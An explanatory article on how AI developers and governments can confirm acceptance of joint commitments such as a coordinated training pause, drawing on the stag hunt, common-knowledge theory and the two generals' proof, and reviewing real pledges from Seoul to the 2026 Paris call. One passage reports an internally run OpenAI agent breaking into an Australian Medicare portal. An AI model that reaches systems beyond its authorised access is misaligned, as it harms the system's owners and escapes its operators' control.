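# Confirming that joint AI commitments have been received and accepted

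## What must be confirmed before AI developers and governments act together?

A joint commitment is a promise by several parties to act together. In AI policy the usual case is a pause, in which the companies that build the most capable models all stop their largest training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) on the same date. Companies and governments are reluctant to pause alone, so much of the discussion is about conditional commitments, which bind a party only if named others accept them too. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, the industry's proposals depended on mutual collaboration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Each party therefore has to find out what the others have accepted before it can know whether its own promise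 has taken effect.

In this example, two developers, A and B, will each pause all training runs above an agreed size on a set date (the effective date), but only if the other does. A regulator and a monitor observe them. The monitor is an independent body that has access to both companies and reports to others on what the companies know or do. A joint pause is worth 1 to each developer, pausing alone is worth −4, and not pausing is worth 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

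| | B pauses | B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| **A keeps training** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and others would work as long as pausing alone hurts much more than pausing together helps. If A thinks B has a 50% chance of pausing, A's expected payoff from pausing is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−4) = −1.5, so A keeps training even though it would prefer the joint pause. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses the same payoffs for two generals who can win only by attacking together, with a variable M in place of the 4.

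Every week that one company pauses alone, its rivals can release better models and win over customers, investors and the best researchers, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes both companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

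Game theorists call a game with these payoffs a stag hunt or an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pause and one where neither does, because a developer that switched alone from either would do worse. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear of an uncooperative partner, and in a prisoner's dilemma to greed as well. Confirmation can help with the fear but not the greed. If continuing to train while B paused were worth 2 to A instead of 0, A would keep training even if it were certain that B would pause.

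So the example rests on a disputed assumption about what developers want. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defends a version of that assumption for states racing towards artificial superintelligence, arguing that the dangers are so great that each state prefers joint restraint, though each should race if the other does. That argument depends on the size of the danger. A company that thinks the danger is smaller, or the prize for being ahead is larger, might well have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

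Another view is that a developer needn't wait for anyone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited pause by one company, on its own terms, which ends if the others don't follow. In the example, this amounts to making the 4 smaller. He adds that conditional pauses are not simply easier to ask for, because they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies seldom do. This seems a fair description of A's position, and confirmation is meant to make that evidence less ambiguous.

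### Five facts about one message

Suppose A sends B the text of the pause and asks B to accept it. Five separate things may then be true:

1. A sent the message.
2. The message reached B's system or office (delivery).
3. The message reached someone at B with authority to act on it (receipt).
4. B agreed to the same terms that A sent (acceptance).
5. B paused on the effective date.

Each step can succeed while the next one fails. A's email can leave A's server and get lost on the way. It can arrive at B's general contact address and go unread. B's chief executive can read it and agree to something slightly different, such as a pause that lets current runs finish when A meant all runs to stop. B can accept A's exact terms, and a team that never heard of the pause can still start a large run on the day the pause begins.

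A message can be delivered long before the people who need it receive it. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agency's security team saw the email at 2.12 pm the following day, almost 36 hours later, and that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach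 of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

OpenAI's email wasn't lost, and from the first morning OpenAI could truthfully say that it had notified the Australian government. The email only gave notice and didn't ask for agreement. If it had proposed a joint pause starting within the week, the start date would have passed before the email reached anyone who could speak for the government.

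Acceptance can also be unclear because people can sign the same text and mean different things by it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares the personal comments that signatories attached to the July letter, in which they asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI research. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form such tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. Such differences do little harm in an open letter, but in a pause they could leave A idle while B, in good faith, continues training under its own reading of "training run".

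An acknowledgement (a message saying that an earlier message arrived) doesn't confirm acceptance. If B's legal department writes back "received, thank you", A learns only that its message was delivered and perhaps received.

### Who knows that the other knows

In the best case, B's chief executive accepts A's exact terms and writes back to say so. While the reply is on its way, B knows that both companies have agreed, but A doesn't. When it arrives, A knows that B has accepted, but B doesn't know that A knows. For all B knows, the reply was lost, in which case A is still waiting and will keep training. B therefore has a reason not to act on the agreement yet, and because A can work this out, so does A. A could acknowledge the reply, which would reassure B if the acknowledgment arrived, but A wouldn't know whether it had. Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in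 a Distributed Environment* that when any message may be lost, no number of further messages can remove all such doubt.

Halpern and Moses divide what a group can know into levels. At the lowest level, different members hold different pieces of the knowledge. For example, the regulator might hold A's signed text and the monitor B's, and nobody has compared them to see that they give different sizes for the training runs. At the next level, someone knows the fact. Then everyone knows it, then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The highest level is common knowledge, where all of these statements hold, without end. Each new developer adds to what the parties must know at every level. With a third company, C, A must know that B and C have accepted, that B knows C has accepted, and that C knows B has.

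People create common knowledge every day by saying things in front of each other. Suppose companies A and B have signed an agreement, and an official at the regulator has checked both signatures. If she phoned each company separately to say that both had signed, each would know it, but A would not know whether B had got a call. If she instead told both chief executives in the same room, each would see the other hear it, and see the other notice this, so the agreement would be common knowledge.

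A well-known puzzle shows why the difference matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen her clean forehead, concluded that he was muddy, and said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question. Without the announcement, Alice could not reason this way, because if she were clean, Bob would see no mud and would not know that anyone was muddy. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child privately would have been "no help at all".

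People seem to grasp this without training, if imperfectly. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each hidden behind a bookshelf. They then asked whether the guards could be said to hold beliefs about each other's beliefs nested 18 levels deep. When the guards were in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed. When the guards were hidden, 17.5% agreed, though none should have. Some people appear to mistake "we both know" for "we both know that we both know", and an executive who has privately heard that a rival signed could make the same mistake.

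To confirm a joint commitment, a public statement also has to spell out that commitment. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination mechanisms. A published list of names does this well, since signatories can see each other's names and assume that the others see theirs, but none of them committed to pausing anything.

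Whether A and B need common knowledge depends on how strict they are about acting together. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) starts from the principle that if A may act only when B acts, A must know that B is acting. When the actions have to be simultaneous, this principle implies that A and B need common knowledge. Morris and Shin agree that perfect coordination requires it, but find that coordination can nearly always succeed with a weaker condition called common p-belief, in which everyone assigns a probability of at least p to the fact, at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) criticizes the standard models for predicting failure in cases where it would be rational to coordinate. Common knowledge is probably the best benchmark for a confirmed commitment, with the practical question being how far short of it A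 and B can safely fall.

### Lost, late, false and unwilling

Four different obstacles stand between A and B, and the remedies for them have little in common.

If A sends B a proposal and hears nothing back, A can't tell whether the proposal or B's reply was lost. Suppose each message is lost with probability ε, and B always answers what it receives. A hears nothing if its proposal is lost, which has probability ε, or if the proposal arrives but B's reply is lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given silence, the probability that B never received the proposal is therefore ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε). Morris and Shin note that this is always more than one half. With a loss rate of 1%, it is about 50.3%. A more reliable channel makes silence rarer, but it hardly helps A work out which message was lost.

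Messages can also arrive late. If B's acceptance is conditional on a final message from A, and that message arrives the day after the effective date, A may already have paused alone. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that even when no message is lost, slight uncertainty about when a message arrives can be enough to keep the parties from reaching common knowledge.

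Messages can also be false. Someone may write to A in B's name, or an employee of B may "accept" without the authority to do so, leaving A to pause alone. Checking for this delays true messages. The Australian inbox was prone to hoaxes and staff looked at it once a day, as the minister Katy Gallagher admitted in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency's security team was still checking that OpenAI's report was genuine four days after it arrived. Public announcements can be false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* points out that an announcement produces common knowledge only if it is true, and otherwise produces only common belief. If the official in the room had misread B's signature page, both chief executives would leave confident of something false.

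The last obstacle is that the recipient may prefer not to confirm. B may read and understand the proposal but say nothing, or send a friendly reply that doesn't agree to it. B has no reason to do this under the payoffs in the table, but small changes to them could give it one. B might want to see whether A pauses first, or might not want its investors or the regulator to hold it to a written commitment. Improving the channel doesn't help, because proof that B opened the message is not proof that B agreed. If B says nothing, A can't tell whether B is unwilling or the email was lost.

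In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. She already knows that, but he says it so that she will know he knows it too, and after that he can't pretend otherwise. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to think two speakers had deep mutual knowledge after a blunt remark than after an innuendo.

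Some AI companies have neither clearly accepted nor refused a proposed joint commitment. In March 2026, the protest group StopTheRace.ai was asking AI companies to commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company agreed to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, while Anthropic had expressed interest but had a policy that stopped short of an explicit commitment. Both companies may have answered in good faith, but a competitor deciding whether to halt its own training could not have counted either answer as acceptance.

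## Which joint AI commitments exist, and how was acceptance shown?

AI companies and governments announced several safety commitments between 2023 and December 2026. They signaled acceptance in ways that included being named on a government's website, signing at a White House lunch and posting on social media. None of the commitments described here requires developers to pause training together on a set date.

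### Names on a government's list

In July 2023 the Biden administration published voluntary commitments under which companies promised, among other things, to test their models' security and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first signatories, and Apple, Palantir and others joined later. After Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments. Only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A competitor could have confirmed from the list of signatories that month that Microsoft had accepted the commitments, but not that it still stood by them.

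At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 companies as the first signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. This promise didn't depend on what other companies did. The British government published the list of signatories, which later grew to 20.

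METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 had accepted the Seoul text, but eight other signatories had not published the frameworks they promised. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a framework, but the thresholds are harder to compare because each company sets its own. Two companies can accept the same text and set very different thresholds for stopping.

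The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a more exact record of acceptance. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies sign a form and send it to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission publishes their names. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which the Commission noted on its list, and Meta announced that it wouldn't sign. A competitor could therefore tell which chapter xAI had accepted, and that Meta had received the Code and refused it.

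### Waiting for competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for developing and releasing more capable models. Under earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

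This makes pausing depend on competitors, but it isn't the kind of conditional commitment that developers A and B need. If A has this policy, B can't trigger A's pause by accepting anything, because the condition is how far behind B is, not what B has promised. Even if B were willing to pause, A would keep training if B's models were too close to its own. B also has no obvious way to confirm that the condition holds, since that depends on A's view of its lead.

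The employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to move past this kind of standoff. They accepted the text by adding their names to a public website, which listed 1,171 names at the end of July and more than 1,300 later. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

It's less clear what these signatures mean for the companies. The signatories' comments carry a notice that they are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. The letter calls for action by the US government, which isn't a signatory. Schulman wrote in his comment that he would like AI companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

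Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Associated Press (AP), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), describes his three steps:

1. Leading AI companies give independent outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops.
2. The companies coordinate with one another, with help from the US and other democratic governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
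3. The US and other countries coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI the most feasible agreement. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to the first step immediately. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. This is fairly clear acceptance, although "follow suit" leaves open when OpenAI would start and whether its evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's. On the second step, Altman said he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards and that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, but this didn't amount to accepting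 a limit on the rate of progress.

Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Amodei had made a diagnosis and several proposals, and Musk could have been agreeing with any or all of them. If Anthropic had treated his post as acceptance of the second step, it would have relied on terms Musk never mentioned. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also expressed support for slowing down, but in similarly general terms. In a comment on the July letter, his colleague Stephanie Chan counted him among the AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down, though a leader could want that ability without ever using it.

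Anthropic and OpenAI both promised only one step, letting evaluators into the building, and either company could take it alone. Doing so burdens a company somewhat, but it doesn't give a rival the lead in the way that pausing alone might. For the second step, limits on progress, each company would need to know what the others had accepted, and no company had accepted any particular limit. Amodei argued that even rival countries would give up little strategic advantage under a speed limit that slowed them from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If he's right, the loss from acting alone is smaller than the −4 in the example, and the parties need less certainty about one another. But they would also have to accept a definition of "somewhat fast" and understand it in the same way.

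### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the most visible joint commitment so far. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

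Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the people who personally signed the accord: Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang. Their signatures on the same page remove the doubt that can arise when a draft is circulated and executives approve different versions. Trump posted the document on his social media site, Truth Social, the same day. Each signatory could see the others' names under the same words, which is about as good a confirmation of acceptance as a public event can provide.

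Under the Accord, each company commits to four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, for example for cybersecurity and biological risks, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

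The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. None of these commitments depends on what the other companies do. Each company commits to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and no clause releases Google, for instance, if Meta drops out. The signatories therefore didn't face A's problem, because a company that hired an auditor while its rivals did nothing would have spent some money but wouldn't have stopped training.

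Several executives came to the lunch but didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir. The signature page doesn't show why they didn't sign. Nadella, for example, may have objected to the terms or may have thought they didn't apply to Microsoft. The EU's list had the same limitation, but Meta had publicly announced its refusal.

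The Accord is voluntary. It creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding" (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). It also doesn't identify the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Google could hire a large team to attack its models for months while Meta hired a small firm to read its internal reports, and both could say they had met their commitments.

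It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. A White House statement, which CNA (2026) reported, gave these dates:

| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
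| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

With dates, others can begin to check whether the companies have acted. But the evidence that the companies accepted the dates is weaker than it is for the Accord, because they signed the September text in public, whereas the December dates come from one party's account of a meeting. In that account, the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards but will only "aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditor's job also seems to have changed, from assessing whether a company's controls work in the Accord to monitoring "model safety" in the December statement, which could be much broader.

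Matching the parties' names takes some care. Musk signed for xAI, but the White House said in December that it had met SpaceX. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the two lists are consistent. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that one signatory had stayed away and another had joined.

### The Paris call

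The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November 2026, with many participants joining by video. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the signatories as the Canadian prime minister's office announced them:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
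- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Attendance at the meeting didn't reliably show who accepted the text. The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* doesn't include their countries among the signatories. Executives of seven companies took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but ten companies signed, so at least three accepted the text without an executive at the meeting.

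Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This may be part of why Japan didn't sign, though she didn't reject the call. Finland's position is clearer because the evidence includes both a list that another government released and a public statement by its president, Alexander Stubb, confirming that his country supported the declaration.

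BetaKit points out that the governments of the United States and China did not sign the Paris call, and neither did Google or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris call. Microsoft signed the Paris call after staying off the Accord, and Google and Meta signed only the Accord. Neither document therefore has the signatures of all the leading developers. The Paris list is still open to new signatories, so anyone relying on it also needs to know when it was last updated.

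Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments that signed promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and planned secure channels for whistleblowers. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. None of the reported terms makes one signatory's duties depend on whether another fulfils its own.

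The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments arguably did much the same two years earlier. The newer part is probably that governments took on duties alongside the companies.

### Shared expectations and vague terms

Supporters of such pledges can point to effects. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress under the 2023 commitments, and FedScoop cites a review by MIT Technology Review that found some progress on security testing and on watermarking AI-generated content. It adds that the companies might have done this work anyway. National Law Review considers the White House Accord significant because some of the world's largest technology companies endorsed a principle familiar from banking, that a company's management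 shouldn't be the only judge of its own controls. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start and something "that the whole industry could come to". On this view, a public pledge sets a shared minimum expectation that later agreements can build on.

Critics reply that the parties may expect different things. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei also told AP that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, was among those who objected to the Accord. He told AP that reducing the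 risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

Press accounts of the Paris call differ on what developers promised. ABC Color reports that they promised to establish mechanisms for interrupting their systems, while BetaKit reports that they committed to shutting their systems down when things go wrong. A company could satisfy the first version by building an off switch and never using it. A rival that had read the second would expect the company to switch its model off in an emergency, and might shut down its own model while the company's kept running.

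Precise terms would prevent such misunderstandings, but they seem to discourage companies from signing. Meta refused the detailed EU Code in 2025 and circulated the draft of the one-page Accord a year later. xAI, which had accepted only one chapter of the Code, signed the whole Accord. The comparison is imperfect because the Code is tied to a law that regulators can enforce and the Accord isn't. Even so, the critics seem right that a joint pause needs precise terms. A public signature can prove that two companies accepted the same words, which may be enough for a general promise to behave responsibly. For a pause, A and B would also need those words to specify which training runs must stop, and on what date.

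| Commitment | Who proposed it | Who accepted it | Act of acceptance | Did it depend on others? | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies, later 20 | Listing as a signatory | No | UK government's public list |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Experts working for the European Commission | Many developers; xAI in part; Meta refused | Signed form | No | Commission's public list |
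| Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic alone | Publication | Yes, on its lead over competitors | Anthropic |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | More than 1,300 employees, but no company as such | Name on a website | No | The letter's website |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Amodei | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the first step only | Essay and social media post | First step: no | Each company for itself |
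| White House Accord, September 2026 | Zuckerberg, with Huang and officials | Six companies and Trump | Signatures on one document | No | Trump's post; for the December dates, a White House statement |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Macron, as convenor | Six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations | Signature | No sign of it in the reported terms | French and Canadian governments |

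## Why can acknowledgements alone never give certainty?

Suppose companies A and B have agreed on a text that names the training runs that must stop and the effective date. Each still has to tell the other that it accepts, over a channel that occasionally loses a message. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no number of rounds of confirmation is enough if the companies insist on certainty.

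Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters. Jim Gray retold it in 1978 with two generals, and most people now call it the two generals' problem or the coordinated attack problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem proved unsolvable in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages.

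In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Even on a night when he gets through every time, the generals never manage to arrange an attack.

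For A and B, pausing takes the place of attacking, and an email takes the place of the messenger. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* treats the generals as a team with identical interests, whose only opponent is whatever loses the messages. So A and B could trust each other completely and still fail to coordinate. Halpern also explains that the problem leaves out the probability that a message arrives because it is often very hard to estimate in real networks, where, for example, messages fail when traffic builds up. It is probably no easier to estimate for emails to a chief executive.

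### Removing the last message

A and B might start with two messages, a proposal from A and an acceptance from B. B pauses after sending its acceptance, and A pauses after receiving it. If the acceptance goes missing, B pauses alone. To prevent this, they could add a third message, in which A confirms that the acceptance arrived, and B could wait for that before pausing. But if the confirmation goes missing, A pauses alone. If they add a fourth message and A waits for it before pausing, B will pause alone if that message goes missing.

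Each extra acknowledgement shifts the risk to the other company and barely reduces it. If 1% of messages go missing, the chance that every message except the last arrives is 0.99% with two messages and 0.91% with ten.

Cleverer rules would not help A and B. The proof covers every set of rules in which each company's actions depend only on what it knew at the start, the messages it has received and the time on its clock. Suppose some set of rules sometimes gets both companies to pause and never lets one pause alone.

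1. Of all the exchanges that end with both companies pausing, take one with the fewest delivered messages. Call that number n.
2. If n is greater than zero, some message arrived last. Say that B sent it to A.
3. Now imagine the same exchange, except that this message goes missing, and so does everything that either company sends afterwards.
4. B can't tell the difference. In the original exchange nothing reached B after A got the last message, and nothing reaches B after that point now. B therefore pauses, as it did before.
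5. The rules never let B pause alone, so A must pause too, without having received the last message.
6. Both companies have now paused after only n − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the choice of n. So n must be zero.
7. If n is zero, both companies pause without receiving anything at all. But they had no plan to pause unless they agreed on it, so no such rules exist.

With the three messages above, A can't tell whether its confirmation arrived. If A is going to pause anyway, B has to be willing to pause even if the confirmation never arrives, so the confirmation was unnecessary. B's acceptance is then the last message that matters. By the same argument, it is unnecessary too, and so is the proposal.

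The possibility of losing a message can cause trouble even on a night when every message arrives. A has to choose its rules before it knows which messages will arrive, so the rules must be safe in every case that could happen. Halpern and Moses say the crucial point is that what the generals should do depends on which situations they consider possible, as well as on the one they are in.

### What everyone knows

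The proof shows that A and B will fail without giving much sense of what they lack. Halpern and Moses identified the missing ingredient as common knowledge, the highest of their levels of group knowledge. In their notation, for any fact φ:

- **Eφ** means that everyone in the group knows φ.
- **Eᵏφ** repeats this k times. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and in general Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ).
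- **Cφ**, common knowledge of φ, means that Eᵏφ holds for every k, however large.

Here, a company knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with everything the company has seen so far.

Let φ be "A is willing to pause". Each message that arrives adds one level:

| Messages delivered | What the latest one adds | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A's proposal) | B knows that A is willing | E |
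| 2 (B's acceptance) | A knows that B knows this | E² |
| 3 (A's confirmation) | B knows that A knows that B knows this | E³ |
| k | One more "knows that" | Eᵏ |

Some tasks need only a finite number of levels. If k children have muddy foreheads, for example, Eᵏ is enough for them to work out that they are muddy. A joint pause needs C, so no finite number of levels is enough.

Suppose the rules never let one company pause alone, and companies A and B are both pausing now. A acts on what it has seen, so it would also be pausing in any other situation where it had seen the same things. B would be pausing in those situations too, because the rules never let A pause alone. A therefore knows that both are pausing, and by the same reasoning so does B. In every situation the rules allow, then, if both are pausing, both know it. Each company can use this fact to reason about the other, so each knows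 that the other knows, and the argument repeats for every level.

The other half of the explanation is that C can't come from messages that might not arrive. Two situations are linked if at least one company can't tell them apart. Eφ holds if φ is true in every situation one link away, Eᵏφ if φ is true in every situation k links away, and Cφ if φ is true in every situation reachable by any number of links.

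Suppose all three messages arrived. A can't tell whether its confirmation arrived, so this situation is linked to a second one where the confirmation was lost. In the second situation, B can't tell whether its acceptance arrived, so it is linked to a third where only the proposal arrived. In the third, A has heard nothing and can't tell whether its proposal arrived, so it is linked to a fourth where no message arrived and nobody pauses. "Both companies are pausing" is therefore false only three links away from the real situation, so it isn't common knowledge. If a thousand messages were delivered, the chain would be a thousand links long but would still end in a situation where no message arrived.

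Halpern and Moses prove this for any channel that meets two conditions: it is always possible that no more messages will arrive, and a party that hears nothing can't rule out that none of its own messages arrived. On such a channel, anything that is common knowledge after an exchange would also have been common knowledge at that moment if every message had been lost. If A and B share a clock, for instance, then at noon on the effective date they have common knowledge of the time and date, but not that anyone accepted anything. Halpern adds that they can't even have common knowledge that a single message got through. For the generals, it follows that any correct set of rules "guarantees that neither party ever attacks".

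Fagin and colleagues show that the impossibility doesn't depend on C requiring infinitely many beliefs, which no real company can hold about its rival. If each party can only ever be in a finite number of different states, as is true of any real computer, C is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough k. The parties still can't attain C, so they can't attain that Eᵏ either. Roughly speaking, its k is too large for the parties to count to.

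### Asking only that the other side pauses eventually

A and B may not need to act simultaneously. In a year-long pause, it would hardly matter if B stopped a week after A. They could weaken the requirement to "if either company pauses, the other will pause at some point".

Halpern and Moses prove that neither company ever pauses under rules that guarantee even this much. Suppose the last message to arrive before both companies have paused goes missing, along with every message after it. The sender doesn't notice and pauses. The recipient must then pause at some point too, although it will never receive another message. So that message wasn't needed. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the argument again ends with companies that pause even if no messages arrive.

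Acknowledging forever doesn't help either. Halpern and Moses describe an exchange in which every messenger arrives and the generals never stop acknowledging. The generals reach every level Eᵏ sooner or later, but they never reach eventual common knowledge, which the weaker requirement needs. In that state, everyone will at some time know both the fact and that the state holds.

This seems to be the most useful part of the theory for anyone designing a pause, because it distinguishes delayed messages from lost ones. A and B could tolerate a late start, but they can't reach certainty if a message might never arrive.

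### The premises, and how to drop them

The impossibility rests on three premises:

1. Any message may go missing, and so may every message after it.
2. If no messages arrive, neither company pauses.
3. One-sided action must never happen, not even in a very unlikely case.

The proof needs all of them, so each practical remedy works by giving one up.

| Remedy | Premise it gives up | What A and B rely on instead |
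|---|---|---|
| Meeting in the same room | 1 | Each sees the other hear |
| A channel that guarantees delivery by a deadline | 1 | Whoever runs the channel |
| A date on which both pause unless they hear otherwise | 2 | A law or an earlier agreement |
| Sending the same message by several routes | 3 | The small chance that all of them fail |
| A short pause that ends if the other doesn't follow | 3 | Being able to afford some time alone |

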